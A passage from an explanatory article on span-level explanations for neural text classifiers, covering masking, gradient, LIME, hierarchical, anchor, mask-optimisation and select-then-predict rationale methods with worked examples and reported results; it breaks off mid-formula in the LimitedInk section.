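# Span-level explanations for text classifiers

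## What is a span-level explanation of a text classifier?

A text classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a piece of text. Email services use classifiers to catch spam, social media companies to flag abusive posts, and businesses to sort customer reviews. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which reach a decision by arithmetic on millions of stored numbers, so nobody can find the reason for a decision by reading the program. Researchers in explainable AI try to supply the reason in other ways. One is a span-level explanation, which points to a few consecutive words, either in the text being classified or in one of the labelled examples used to train the classifier.

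### One review, four answers

Suppose a classifier receives the restaurant review "The food was good, but the service was not worth the wait" together with the word "service", and returns the label *negative*. The extra word specifies which aspect to judge, since the same review is positive about the food. In *On Sample Based Explanation Methods for NLP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2021) built classifiers of this kind by joining the aspect to the full text of the review. Their classifier for the MAMS collection of reviews reached 88.3% accuracy.

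Someone who asks why the classifier returned *negative* could get any of four answers. Like the review itself, the probability and the training review below are invented.

| Kind of answer | What the person sees |
|---|---|
| Label with its probability | Service: negative, 92% |
| Highlighted phrase in the review | The food was good, but the service was **not worth the wait**. |
| Whole training review | We booked for my sister's birthday. Lovely room, and the best pasta I have had in years. Our waiter forgot the starters, then apologised and took them off the bill. Parking is hard on a Friday. (Service: negative) |
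| Highlighted phrase in the training review | … Our waiter **forgot the starters**, then apologised and took them off the bill. … |

The probability shows how strongly the classifier favors a label, but not why. Marking the phrase "not worth the wait" shows where in the review a cause lies. The birthday review is a precedent, an example from which the classifier may have learned what bad service looks like. It also mentions pasta, an apology and parking, so marking "forgot the starters" narrows the precedent to three words.

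### Tokens, scores and training

Before a classifier processes a review, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A span is an unbroken run of tokens. For example, "not worth the wait" is a span, but "not" and "wait" alone don't form one because other words separate them. A highlight is a set of tokens or spans marked to explain a decision. Researchers call the marked text a rationale when it is supposed to be enough to justify the label.

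For each possible label the network computes a raw score, the logit. A standard function, softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit for label $i$, and the sum runs over all labels. If the review gets logits of 3.2 for negative, 0.4 for positive and −0.5 for neutral, the probability of negative is about 92%.

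Cross-entropy loss measures how badly the classifier did on an example whose correct label is known. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. The correct label here is *negative*, so the loss is about 0.08. If the correct label were *positive*, which the classifier gave a probability of under 6%, the loss would be about 2.9.

Training lowers this loss over many labelled examples by adjusting the network's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its output. Each adjustment uses the gradient, a list with one entry per parameter for how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew slightly. Training then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. People usually start with a network already trained on a large body of general text and continue training it on their own labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning.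 Zhang, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a general-purpose language network, and changed only its last two layers and the output stage, about 12 million parameters.

The simplest way to probe the trained classifier is to mask some tokens with a blank symbol, run the classifier again and compare the outputs. If masking "not worth the wait" cut the logit for negative from 3.2 to 0.3, and left the other labels slightly ahead, the classifier evidently relied heavily on that phrase. Gradients can serve the same purpose without masking. Each token enters the network as a list of numbers, and the gradient of the loss with respect to those numbers shows how sensitive the output is to that token.

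### Two places to look for the reason

Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) point out in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* that a prediction depends on the input text and the parameters. It can be explained in terms of either one. Input attribution holds the parameters fixed and is used to find which parts of the text affected the output. Training-data attribution is used to find which training examples gave the classifier the parameters that led to the output.

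Testing a phrase in the review takes far less computation than testing the training examples. One can delete the phrase and run the classifier once more, but testing the training examples would mean retraining the classifier without each one in turn and checking whether the prediction changes. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, avoided this retraining by using influence functions, a technique from robust statistics, to estimate how a prediction's loss would change if one training example were given slightly more weight.

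The theory guarantees accuracy only under conditions that deep networks do not meet, so Han and colleagues tested the estimates on a sentiment classifier. They removed the 10% of training examples with the most positive estimated influence on a prediction and retrained the classifier. Its confidence fell by 6.0% on average, compared with 1.7% when they removed a random 10%. The estimates therefore appear to identify examples that affect the prediction, at least as a group.

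Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that the two families differ mainly in what they score. Both rely on removing things and observing the output, computing gradients, and fitting a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour. This overlap helps make training spans possible, since a tool that scores parts of a text can also score parts of a training text.

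The two kinds of attribution give different information. A highlight on "not worth the wait" doesn't show where the classifier learned its response to those words, and the birthday review doesn't show which words in the new review triggered that response. The two also don't always agree. In sentiment analysis, Han and colleagues found that training examples containing the most salient word of the classified text tended to have more influence on the prediction. They found the opposite in natural language inference, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

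A span-level explanation can highlight part of the classified text or part of a training example. Highlighting the classified text refines input attribution. Highlighting a training example combines input attribution with instance attribution, usually by estimating how much of the example's influence depends on the span. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, call their version of this combination training-feature attribution. Their example is a classifier for toxic tweets that labels the harmless "yo! that's sick" as toxic. Retrieving "shut up!" from the training data gives a hint of what went wrong, and highlighting its exclamation mark gives a much better one. Highlighting a training example can also expose a pattern that is absent from the classified text, which highlighting the classified text cannot do.

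### Faithful, plausible, useful

An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the classifier used, and its plausibility is how convincing people find it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for often conflating the two and called for separate tests. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, also lists utility, which is whether the explanation helps a person achieve a goal, such as deciding when to rely on the output.

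The restaurant review shows how plausibility and faithfulness can differ. Suppose that complaints about service in the training data nearly always followed the word "but", and that the fine-tuned classifier now returns *negative* whenever "but" comes shortly before "service". Highlighting "not worth the wait" would then be plausible but unfaithful, while highlighting "but" would be faithful even though most people would take it for a malfunction. One could test whether the classifier follows this pattern by feeding in "The food was good, but the service was even better" and seeing whether the label stays negative.

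An explanation's usefulness depends on who reads it. The restaurant's manager wants to know what to fix, so highlighting "not worth the wait" helps even if the classifier ignored those words and relied on "but". A developer would need to see "but". Someone who has already read the twelve-word review may gain nothing from any highlight, even a faithful one.

Real classifiers behave in ways similar to the made-up "but" classifier. Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained a classifier on film reviews and tested it on 100 reviews that contained a numerical score such as "8/10". When they replaced each score with ten minus its value and left the prose unchanged, the predicted sentiment flipped in 34% of the reviews. The score is an artifact, because it correlates with the label in the training data but the task is to judge sentiment from the prose. In their tweet classifier, masking an exclamation mark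 flipped the label 7.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for a random token. A faithful highlight would have to mark these scores and exclamation marks, but a person choosing highlights by eye would probably skip them.

People's approval is therefore poor evidence of faithfulness. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of texts in which people have marked the evidence for each label, treats agreement with those marks as a measure of plausibility only. To measure faithfulness, it reruns the classifier without the text the explanation highlights (comprehensiveness) or with only that text (sufficiency).

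If people make better decisions after seeing explanations, that also doesn't prove the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight misrepresents what the classifier used. Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about explanations that mislead people, as when a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a convincing but unfaithful explanation for the system's reasoning.

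Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation of a neural network will be perfectly faithful, since explanations lose information by simplifying. They propose asking how faithful a method is, for which task and on which inputs. Even a method with a strong claim to faithfulness may not make sense to readers. Han and colleagues note that gradient scores are faithful by construction in a narrow sense, because they measure how the loss responds to a tiny change in a token. The tokens they highlight may still seem arbitrary to a reader.

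### The case for spans

The argument for spans makes two claims, one about classified texts and one about training texts, and both still need testing.

Scoring words one at a time loses their context. In the restaurant review, "worth" looks like praise without the "not" before it, and a reader given only word scores has to put the phrase back together. *Beyond Word Importance*, a 2018 paper on an older type of neural network, made an early case for scoring phrases as well as words in sentiment analysis. Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, give the example "a waste of good performance", which a classifier correctly labels negative. A standard word-scoring method picks out "waste" but doesn't explain why "good" failed to make the label positive. Their method scores pieces of the text at several sizes,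 shows that the neighbouring words override "good", and ranks "waste of good" as the most important span. Few people would choose that span, since it stops before its noun, but a span can reflect the classifier's behaviour closely without reading well as a phrase.

Word scores can also be hard to read because, according to *What You Read is What You Classify* (Berman, Merritt and colleagues, 2026), existing methods either pick out scattered tokens or give a low score to a great many of them. Units can also be too large. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets users choose the units, and describes a language model deciding whether to recommend a restaurant to a customer who would not eat raw meat. The restaurant served only steak tartare. Scoring whole sentences identified the two relevant sentences but did not show whether the model had taken into account that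 tartare was the only dish. Separating out phrases such as "signature and only dish" answered that question and raised the tool's measure of fidelity from 0.77 to 0.96. This is a single worked example, and the user already knew what to look for.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues argue that a long training example may be difficult or impossible to understand as an explanation, and that the decision may depend on only one part of it. One of their test reviews praises a restaurant's food but says "service really suffers when it gets crowded". A method that scores whole examples gave as its top explanation a review of a tourist favourite with fast service and average, starchy food, but didn't show which remark mattered. Their span-based method returned a review with mediocre food and "pretty good" service, and marked the relevant spans in both texts. The marking helps, but a reader may still wonder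 why praise for one restaurant's service should explain a complaint about another's.

In a long text, a score for the whole example may hide evidence that sits in a few words. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* by fine-tuning language models on invented facts, so that they knew which documents each fact came from. In one setting, a gradient-based method that averaged its scores over every token of a document recovered 1% of the right documents. Counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised that to 30%, and also changing the loss function raised it to 100%.

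This is good evidence that influence can be concentrated in a few tokens, but weaker evidence that it is concentrated in spans, because the ten tokens need not be adjacent and the models were answering questions, not classifying reviews. The benefit was also smaller on FTRACE-TREX, an existing collection of factual texts. There, Yu and colleagues removed the top-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured how far its accuracy fell. With the new loss function, ranking documents by their ten best tokens instead of all their tokens changed the drop in accuracy by at most six percentage points, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

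## How is the deciding span found after a prediction has been made?

People who want to explain a classifier usually have a finished one and don't want to rebuild it. Post-hoc methods, such as masking and gradients, can explain it without changing its parameters. Researchers designed most of these methods to score single words. To score phrases, they have to decide how to give several words a single score and which of the many possible phrases to try.

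### Masking a phrase

The simplest score for a phrase is the amount by which the label's logit falls when the phrase disappears. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, write it as

$$\phi(p) = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus p})$$

Here $s(x)$ is the logit for the full text, and $s(x_{\setminus p})$ is the logit for the text with the phrase $p$ replaced by padding tokens, the blanks that fill out short texts. A positive score means the phrase supported the label.

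Take the review "It was not worth the money", with these invented logits for *negative*:

| Masked words | Logit for negative | Score (fall from 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | |
| "not" | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| "worth" | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| "not worth" | 0.2 | 1.8 |

Masking "not" leaves "worth the money", which is praise, so the logit drops below zero. Masking "worth" changes little. The two word scores add up to 3.4, but masking the whole phrase lowers the logit by only 1.8, because removing "worth" as well as "not" leaves no praise. Adding the word scores would therefore overstate the phrase's importance by nearly a factor of two.

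The gap of 1.6 is the interaction between the two words, a quantity from game theory. It compares the logits with both words visible, with only one visible and with neither:

$$\gamma = s(\text{both}) - s(\text{only "not"}) - s(\text{only "worth"}) + s(\text{neither}) = 2.0 - 1.6 + 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.6$$

If the words acted independently, their interaction would be zero and adding their scores would be safe. Word scores can also misrepresent individual words. In Jin and colleagues' example, "not interesting", masking "interesting" makes the text less negative, so the method marks "interesting" as a negative word.

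Masking the phrase as a unit fixes the addition problem, but the score still depends on the rest of the text. If the review went on to complain about the price again, masking "not worth" might barely move the logit. To reduce this dependence, Jin and colleagues used a language model to write 20 alternative versions of the ten words around the phrase. They masked the phrase in each version and averaged the drops in the logit. They compared these scores with people's ratings of how positive or negative each phrase was, using sentences from film reviews. For BERT, a widely used language network, the correlation rose from 0.41 with ordinary masking to 0.66. For the LSTM, an older type of network, it rose from 0.49 to 0.56, and giving the network only the phrase did about as well.

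The ratings record how readers understand a phrase, so a higher correlation with them is mainly evidence of plausibility. Averaged over contexts, the score measures the phrase's typical effect on the classifier, which may differ from its effect in the review being explained.

### Pooling gradients over a phrase

Masking requires running the classifier once per phrase, whereas a single gradient computation covers every token. The gradient has one entry for each number in a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token. A common way to score a token is to multiply each gradient entry by the matching embedding entry and add up the products. Adding the scores of a phrase's tokens gives a score for the phrase.

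But a gradient only measures the slope at one point, and the slope can be zero even when the input matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though the input is the only reason the output is 1. A classifier that is already sure of its label can behave the same way.

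Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline $x'$, such as a text made only of padding tokens. It moves from there to the real text in a straight line and accumulates the gradient along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the classifier's output for the label and $x_i$ is one number in an embedding. In practice, software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient computations. The scores satisfy completeness, which means they add up to exactly $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the outputs for the real text and the baseline.

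Completeness makes a plain sum the natural way to pool the scores, but it fixes only the total for the whole text. A phrase's share of that total depends on the path from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, using inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values, which average each input's effect over every order of adding the inputs, split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either result "somewhat subjective". They also prove that integrated gradients is the only path method that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, cautions that proofs of this kind fix the class of methods and the path in advance.

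The pooled score agrees with masking if the baseline blanks out only the phrase. In the invented review, the scores for "not" and "worth" would then add up to 1.8. With the usual all-blank baseline, the sum could be higher or lower.

The method of combining each token's numbers into one score also matters. In *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) tried both adding the numbers and taking their norm, which discards the signs, on a BERT classifier of film reviews. With integrated gradients, removing the top-ranked words lowered the probability of the correct label by an average of 0.53 when they used the sum and 0.27 when they used the norm. Without the signs, words that oppose the label can rank as highly as words that support it.

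### LIME with phrases as units

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, needs only the classifier's outputs. It makes many copies of the text with random words missing, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The fit minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

where $f(z)$ is the classifier's output for a copy $z$, and $z'$ is a row of ones and zeros that records which words the copy kept. The linear model $g$ adds up one weight per kept word, and $\pi(z)$ makes copies close to the original count more. The weights are the explanation, and LIME limits how many of them can differ from zero.

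Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME highlighted words including "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

A linear model has no term for interactions. Fitting one to the four invented logits above, with equal weight on each, gives "not" a score of 2.2 and "worth" a score of −0.4. These add up to 1.8, but the fitted model misses each logit by 0.4. The score for "worth" is now negative, whereas masking gave it +0.4. Neither sign is wrong, because "worth" supports the label when "not" is present and opposes it when "not" is missing.

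LIME can switch whole phrases on and off instead of single words. Ribeiro and colleagues already did something similar for images by hiding whole patches of similar pixels. If "not worth" is a single unit, each copy contains either both words or neither, and the phrase gets a weight of 1.8. However, someone has to choose the units beforehand, and the result doesn't show whether one word in a unit accounts for all of its weight. Brinner and Zarrieß avoided choosing fixed units by masking random runs of four tokens and fitting a weight for each token.

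Masking and LIME also work on a classifier that runs on someone else's server, whereas gradient methods need access to the model's parameters. Sun notes that researchers have recently adapted both kinds of method to text-generating language models.

### Too many spans to try

A text of $n$ tokens contains $n(n+1)/2$ spans. A 200-token review has 20,100, so masking each one would take 20,100 runs of the classifier to explain one decision. Considering only spans of up to five tokens reduces the number to 990. A length limit also prevents the highest-scoring span from being most of the review, which can happen because masking more text usually removes more evidence. Chen and colleagues capped spans at five words when they showed explanations to people, because their method sometimes ranked very long spans first.

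A parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, can supply a shorter list of candidate spans. If it divides every phrase into two parts until only words remain, a 200-word text yields 399 pieces. Jin and colleagues scored the phrases in such trees. A sentence splitter gives fewer and larger units. But the span that decides a prediction may not be a grammatical phrase. For example, Chen and colleagues' method ranked "waste of good" first, a span that a parser would never produce.

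Another shortcut is to score single words, keep the highest-scoring ones and join any that are adjacent. In the invented review, this would select "not" and could easily leave out "worth". Brinner and Zarrieß's experiments suggest that the joined words often make poor spans. They used film reviews in which people had marked the evidence, and measured agreement with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly selected items. Plain gradient scores matched the words people had marked about as well as masking five-token windows did (F1 of 0.44 against 0.43). For whole spans, which counted only if they overlapped a marked span by more than half, the gradient method scored 0.04 and the windows 0.13.

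### Building phrases from interactions

Hierarchical methods use the classifier's own behaviour to decide where phrases begin and end. Chen and colleagues' method, HEDGE, works from the top down:

1. Start with the whole text as one span.
2. For every place where one could cut a current span, calculate the interaction between the two pieces. Average it over versions of the text with the neighbouring spans visible or masked.
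3. Cut where the interaction is weakest.
4. Feed each new piece to the classifier alone. Its score is the output for the predicted label minus the highest output for any other label.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until only single words remain.

In the invented review, "not" and "worth" would tend to stay in the same span until late in the process because of their interaction of 1.6. The method examines many possible cuts but scores only 399 spans in a 200-word text, including the whole text. A high score means the classifier would assign the label given that span alone. The span may not have been necessary, though, since other parts of the text might also have been enough.

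The hierarchy can help explain a classifier's mistake. Chen and colleagues compared two classifiers on a positive film review containing "not a bad". BERT classified the review correctly, and HEDGE separated out the phrase at the first step. An LSTM classified it as negative, and its hierarchy showed that "bad" pushed the prediction toward negative while "not" had no effect.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the top-ranked spans worked as units by scattering each span's words at random through its sentence. On one collection of film reviews, BERT's probability for its predicted label fell by 0.12 on average, compared with 0.02 for the LSTM. This fits the idea that BERT relies more on phrases than the LSTM does. But scattering words also garbles the sentence, and they report no comparison with randomly chosen spans.

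One can also build the hierarchy from the bottom up by merging words that interact strongly. Jin and colleagues did this with a classifier that identifies relations between people, and found "a sister" followed by a person's name as a pattern for siblings. Chen and colleagues found that merging worked worse than cutting. The calculation makes larger errors at the word level, where it has the most pieces to handle, and later merges build on those errors. *PE* (2024), which proposes a faster way to build hierarchies, criticises HEDGE for ignoring interactions between non-adjacent words.

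### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, replaced scores with rules. An anchor is a set of words that nearly guarantees the prediction whatever happens to the rest of the text. In "This movie is not bad", the anchor for *positive* is "not" and "bad". Formally, a set of words $A$ qualifies if

$$P\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ contains } A\big) \ge 0.95$$

where $f(x)$ is the label of the original text and $z$ is a randomly altered copy. The search begins with no words and adds one at a time, each time choosing the word that gives the most reliable rule, until the rule passes the threshold. Short anchors are preferable because they apply to more texts. The algorithm saves runs of the classifier by testing the promising candidates more often than the others.

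Anchors captures the joint effect of "not" and "bad" without adding up word scores, but the words in an anchor don't have to be adjacent. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) shows an anchor for a positive restaurant review that consists of "great", "not", "bad" and "fine". The four words come from three different clauses, and altered copies of the review that kept all four were still classified as positive 97% of the time. The reader gets a reliable rule but has to work out which words belong together.

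Lopardo and colleagues also examined the public software, which by default replaces each word outside the anchor with "UNK" with a probability of one half, although the 2018 paper describes replacing words with similar ones. They prove that, in an idealised version of the search, the anchor never includes words the classifier ignores. However, the anchor can omit a word the classifier uses if that word occurs often enough. Suppose a classifier returns *positive* whenever a review contains "great", and a review contains it five times. Even if the anchor leaves out "great", all five copies are replaced in only one of 32 altered texts on average, so the prediction stays *positive* about 97% of the time.

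### Optimising a mask

Brinner and Zarrieß avoid listing candidate spans. Their method, MaRC, gives each word a mask value $\lambda$ between 0 (blank) and 1 (fully visible) and adjusts all the values together by gradient descent, while the classifier stays fixed. For any mask there are two versions of the text:

$$x_{\text{keep}} = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)b \qquad\qquad x_{\text{rest}} = (1-\lambda)x + \lambda b$$

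Here $x$ stands for the embeddings of the text and $b$ for those of padding tokens. The first version shows the highlighted words and the second shows everything else. MaRC looks for the mask that minimises

$$-\mathcal{L}(x_{\text{keep}}) + \mathcal{L}(x_{\text{rest}}) + \alpha_\lambda\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lambda_i\Big)^2 - \alpha_\sigma\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log \sigma_i$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the logarithm of the probability of the label.

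The first term provides sufficiency, since it is low when the highlighted words alone produce the label. The second provides comprehensiveness, since it is low when the remaining words do not produce it. Without the second term, the method might highlight only one of three complaints in a review, because one would be enough for the label. The third term penalises large highlights, and $\alpha_\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

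The last term makes the highlight compact, which here means a few connected phrases. MaRC does not set the mask values directly. Each word $i$ has a weight $w_i$ and a width $\sigma_i$, and its weight spreads to the words around it:

$$\lambda_j = \text{sigmoid}\Big(\sum_i w_i\, e^{-(i-j)^2/\sigma_i}\Big)$$

The sigmoid function maps any number to the range 0 to 1. If a word has a width of 4, its immediate neighbours receive 78% of its weight, words two places away 37%, and words four places away 2%. Raising the weight of "worth" therefore also makes "not" more visible. The last term of the objective rewards large widths, but the logarithm makes each further increase count for less. A width can still shrink where a sharp edge improves the other terms, so a highlight can stop abruptly at the end of a phrase.

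The three criteria come from earlier work on classifiers that learn to select their own rationales, but MaRC needs only an ordinary trained classifier. Brinner and Zarrieß tested it on 200 film reviews in which people had marked the evidence, using a BERT model that classified film reviews with 96.5% accuracy. The last two columns below give the average fall in the correct label's probability when the classifier was given only the top-ranked words, and when it was given everything else.

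| Method | Word match (F1) | Span match (F1) | Fall with only top words (lower is better) | Fall without top words (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.473 | 0.163 | 0.028 | 0.518 |
| MaRC without the reward for width | 0.447 | 0.091 | 0.036 | 0.535 |
| Masking five-token windows | 0.432 | 0.125 | 0.022 | 0.415 |
| LIME with four-token runs | 0.436 | 0.076 | 0.047 | 0.496 |
| Integrated gradients, added up | 0.431 | 0.071 | 0.048 | 0.528 |
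| Shapley values, estimated by sampling | 0.428 | 0.079 | −0.015 | 0.728 |

MaRC agreed best with people, especially on whole spans, although its span match of 0.163 is low. Much of that lead comes from the reward for width, which barely affects the last two columns, so favouring connected phrases reduced faithfulness only slightly in this test. Shapley values did much better in those columns. Brinner and Zarrieß point out that the Shapley procedure closely resembles the tests, since it also adds words and checks how the output changes. They chose MaRC's settings by how coherent the highlights looked, which probably favoured agreement with people. MaRC is also slow, taking two to three minutes per review, because each mask requires hundreds of runs and gradient computations.

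### Training a network to make masks

Berman and colleagues move most of that work to a training stage. They train a second network, the Explainer, to produce a mask for any text in one pass, while the classifier's parameters stay fixed. The mask multiplies each token's embedding by a number from 0 to 1, which weakens the token's influence without changing the direction of its embedding. The Explainer's loss has four parts with equal weight:

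$$L = L_{\text{class}} + L_{\text{entropy}} + L_{\text{area}} + L_{\text{smooth}}$$

The first part is the classifier's ordinary loss on the masked text. The second is low when the inverted mask, which shows only the supposedly unimportant tokens, leaves the classifier undecided between all labels. The third penalises masks that reveal a lot of text or fall outside a chosen range of sizes. The fourth adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values. The total is 1 for the mask 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 4 for the mask 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, so training favours unbroken runs.

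Berman and colleagues tested the method only on DNA, although it is meant for text. Their classifier reads sequences of about 250 six-letter DNA tokens and identifies the organism's superkingdom, phylum and genus. The table shows accuracy averaged over classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

| What the classifier sees | Superkingdom | Phylum | Genus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sequence | 99.1% | 97.4% | 71.7% |
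| Masked sequence | 98.4% | 95.5% | 69.9% |
| Inverted mask | 46.7% | 28.2% | 5.7% |
| Mask rounded to 0 or 1 | 76.4% | 52.6% | 40.9% |
| Inverted rounded mask | 44.9% | 26.2% | 4.9% |

The masks clearly separate more useful tokens from less useful ones, but they are not very selective, as about two-thirds of the mask values exceeded 0.5. After rounding, a typical sequence had three visible runs averaging 51 tokens each. The fall in accuracy after rounding is a bigger problem for highlighting, because a highlight either marks a token or doesn't, and the classifier was evidently still using tokens that the original mask had only dimmed. Berman and colleagues also classified the visible runs separately and averaged the results, to check that the classifier was not inferring the label from the gaps between runs. Phylum accuracy was 49.9%, close to the 52.6% for the rounded mask.

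The method also requires a classifier that favours no label when the whole input is masked. The original classifier did favour some labels in that case, because it averaged its internal results over all tokens. Applying the mask a second time, just before the averaging, fixed this.

Speed is the method's clearest advantage. Training the Explainer took 15 hours and 40 minutes on one processor, after which it produced masks for 103,638 sequences in 20 minutes. LIME took an average of 26 seconds to explain one sequence at one level of classification. At that rate, LIME could produce about 2,200 explanations in the time it took to train the Explainer, so someone with only a few hundred texts to explain would finish sooner with LIME.

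## Can a classifier be built to decide from selected spans only?

When a post-hoc method highlights a phrase, the classifier may not have used it. Giving the classifier only the selected words reduces this doubt but may not remove it, because the part of the system that selects the words still processes the whole text. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced the standard design, and some recent versions are almost as accurate as classifiers that receive the whole text.

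### A selector and a predictor

The design joins two neural networks. The selector processes the full text and gives each word a mark of 1 (keep) or 0 (drop). The predictor receives only the kept words, with blanks in place of the others, and returns the label. Nobody shows the selector which words to keep. Both networks learn together from ordinary labelled examples by minimising one cost:

$$\text{cost}(z) = \lVert f(z \odot x) - y \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

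Here $z_t$ is the mark for word $t$, $z \odot x$ is the text with the dropped words blanked out, $f$ is the predictor and $y$ is the correct answer. The first term is the prediction loss. Lei and colleagues used squared error because they were predicting star ratings, while classifiers normally use cross-entropy. The second term penalizes each kept word. The third is the continuity penalty, which increases with each switch between 0 and 1 and so favours unbroken runs, like the smoothness term in Berman and colleagues' method.

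In the restaurant review, keeping "not worth the wait" is penalized for four words and only one switch, because the phrase runs to the end of the text. Keeping "food", "good", "not" and "wait" is also penalized for four words, but for seven switches, so these scattered words would have to predict the label much better to be chosen.

Lei and colleagues tested the design on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. In about 1,000 of the reviews, people had labelled each sentence with the aspect it covered. Of the words selected for the appearance rating, 96.3% came from sentences about appearance, compared with 80.6% for a model that ranked words by attention weights, which control how much each word contributes inside the network. These results show that the selector found the right topic, but not that it found the words behind the rating. *Rethinking Cooperative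 Rationalization* (2019) points out that the test is fairly easy, since reviewers often cover an aspect in a single sentence.

### Training a yes-or-no choice

The selector is hard to train because its marks provide no useful gradient. A tiny change in its parameters usually leaves every mark as it was, so the loss doesn't change. The probability it gives each possible selection does change smoothly, so one could instead minimise the average loss over all selections. But a review of 145 words, the average length in the beer collection, has $2^{145}$ possible selections, more than $10^{43}$, which is too many to compute.

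Lei and colleagues therefore sampled a few selections per review and estimated the gradient from those, using the identity

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}\big[\text{cost}(z)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{cost}(z)\, \nabla \log p(z \mid x)\big]$$

where $p(z \mid x)$ is the selector's probability for selection $z$, and the gradient is with respect to the selector's parameters. Each training step makes the sampled selections less probable in proportion to their cost, so cheap selections gain on expensive ones. The estimate is right on average but varies greatly between samples, which makes training slow and unstable.

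The main alternative is relaxation, which lets the marks take values between 0 and 1 during training. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, use the most common version, Gumbel-softmax. The selector computes two logits for each word, $a$ for keeping it and $b$ for dropping it. Random noise, $g$ and $g'$, turns the comparison into a random draw:

$$s = \frac{e^{(a+g)/\tau}}{e^{(a+g)/\tau} + e^{(b+g')/\tau}}$$

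The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the result is to a yes-or-no choice. If the score for keeping a word is 1 higher than the score for dropping it after noise is added, $s$ is 0.55 at a temperature of 5 and 0.99995 at a temperature of 0.1. Dai and Goebel lower the temperature from 5 to 0.1 during training, so the gradients are steady at first and the choices are nearly binary at the end. Their predictor always receives marks rounded to 0 or 1, and only the gradient calculation uses the soft values. Without rounding, the predictor could use words that the selector had only partly masked, as happened with Berman and colleagues' DNA masks. According to *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024), other systems use relaxations without random draws.

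Even with usable gradients, each network can train well only if the other is already good. The predictor can learn only from the words it receives, and the selector learns which words matter only through the predictor's errors. If the predictor adapts too quickly to poor early selections, its feedback trains the selector to make more of them.

### LimitedInk

The penalty on kept words discourages long selections but doesn't fix their length. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, needed highlights of set lengths for a study with readers, so they built LimitedInk, which takes the number of tokens $k$ as a setting. It works as follows:

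1. The selector, a BERT network, gives each of the $n$ tokens a logit.
2. Gumbel-softmax draws one token from all $n$. The result is a list of numbers close to 1 for that token and close to 0 for the others.
3. LimitedInk repeats the draw $k$ times. Each token's mark is the highest number it received in any draw.
4. A second BERT network classifies the marked text.

The tokens compete for $k$ places, whereas Lei and colleagues' simpler selector decides on each word separately. The same token can win more than one draw, however, which leaves fewer than $k$ tokens marked. The penalty on the marks $m$ corrects for this:

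$$\Omega(m) = \lambda_1 \sum_i |m_i - m_{i-1}| + \lambda_2 \lVert \text{sort}(m) - \hat m \rVert_1$$

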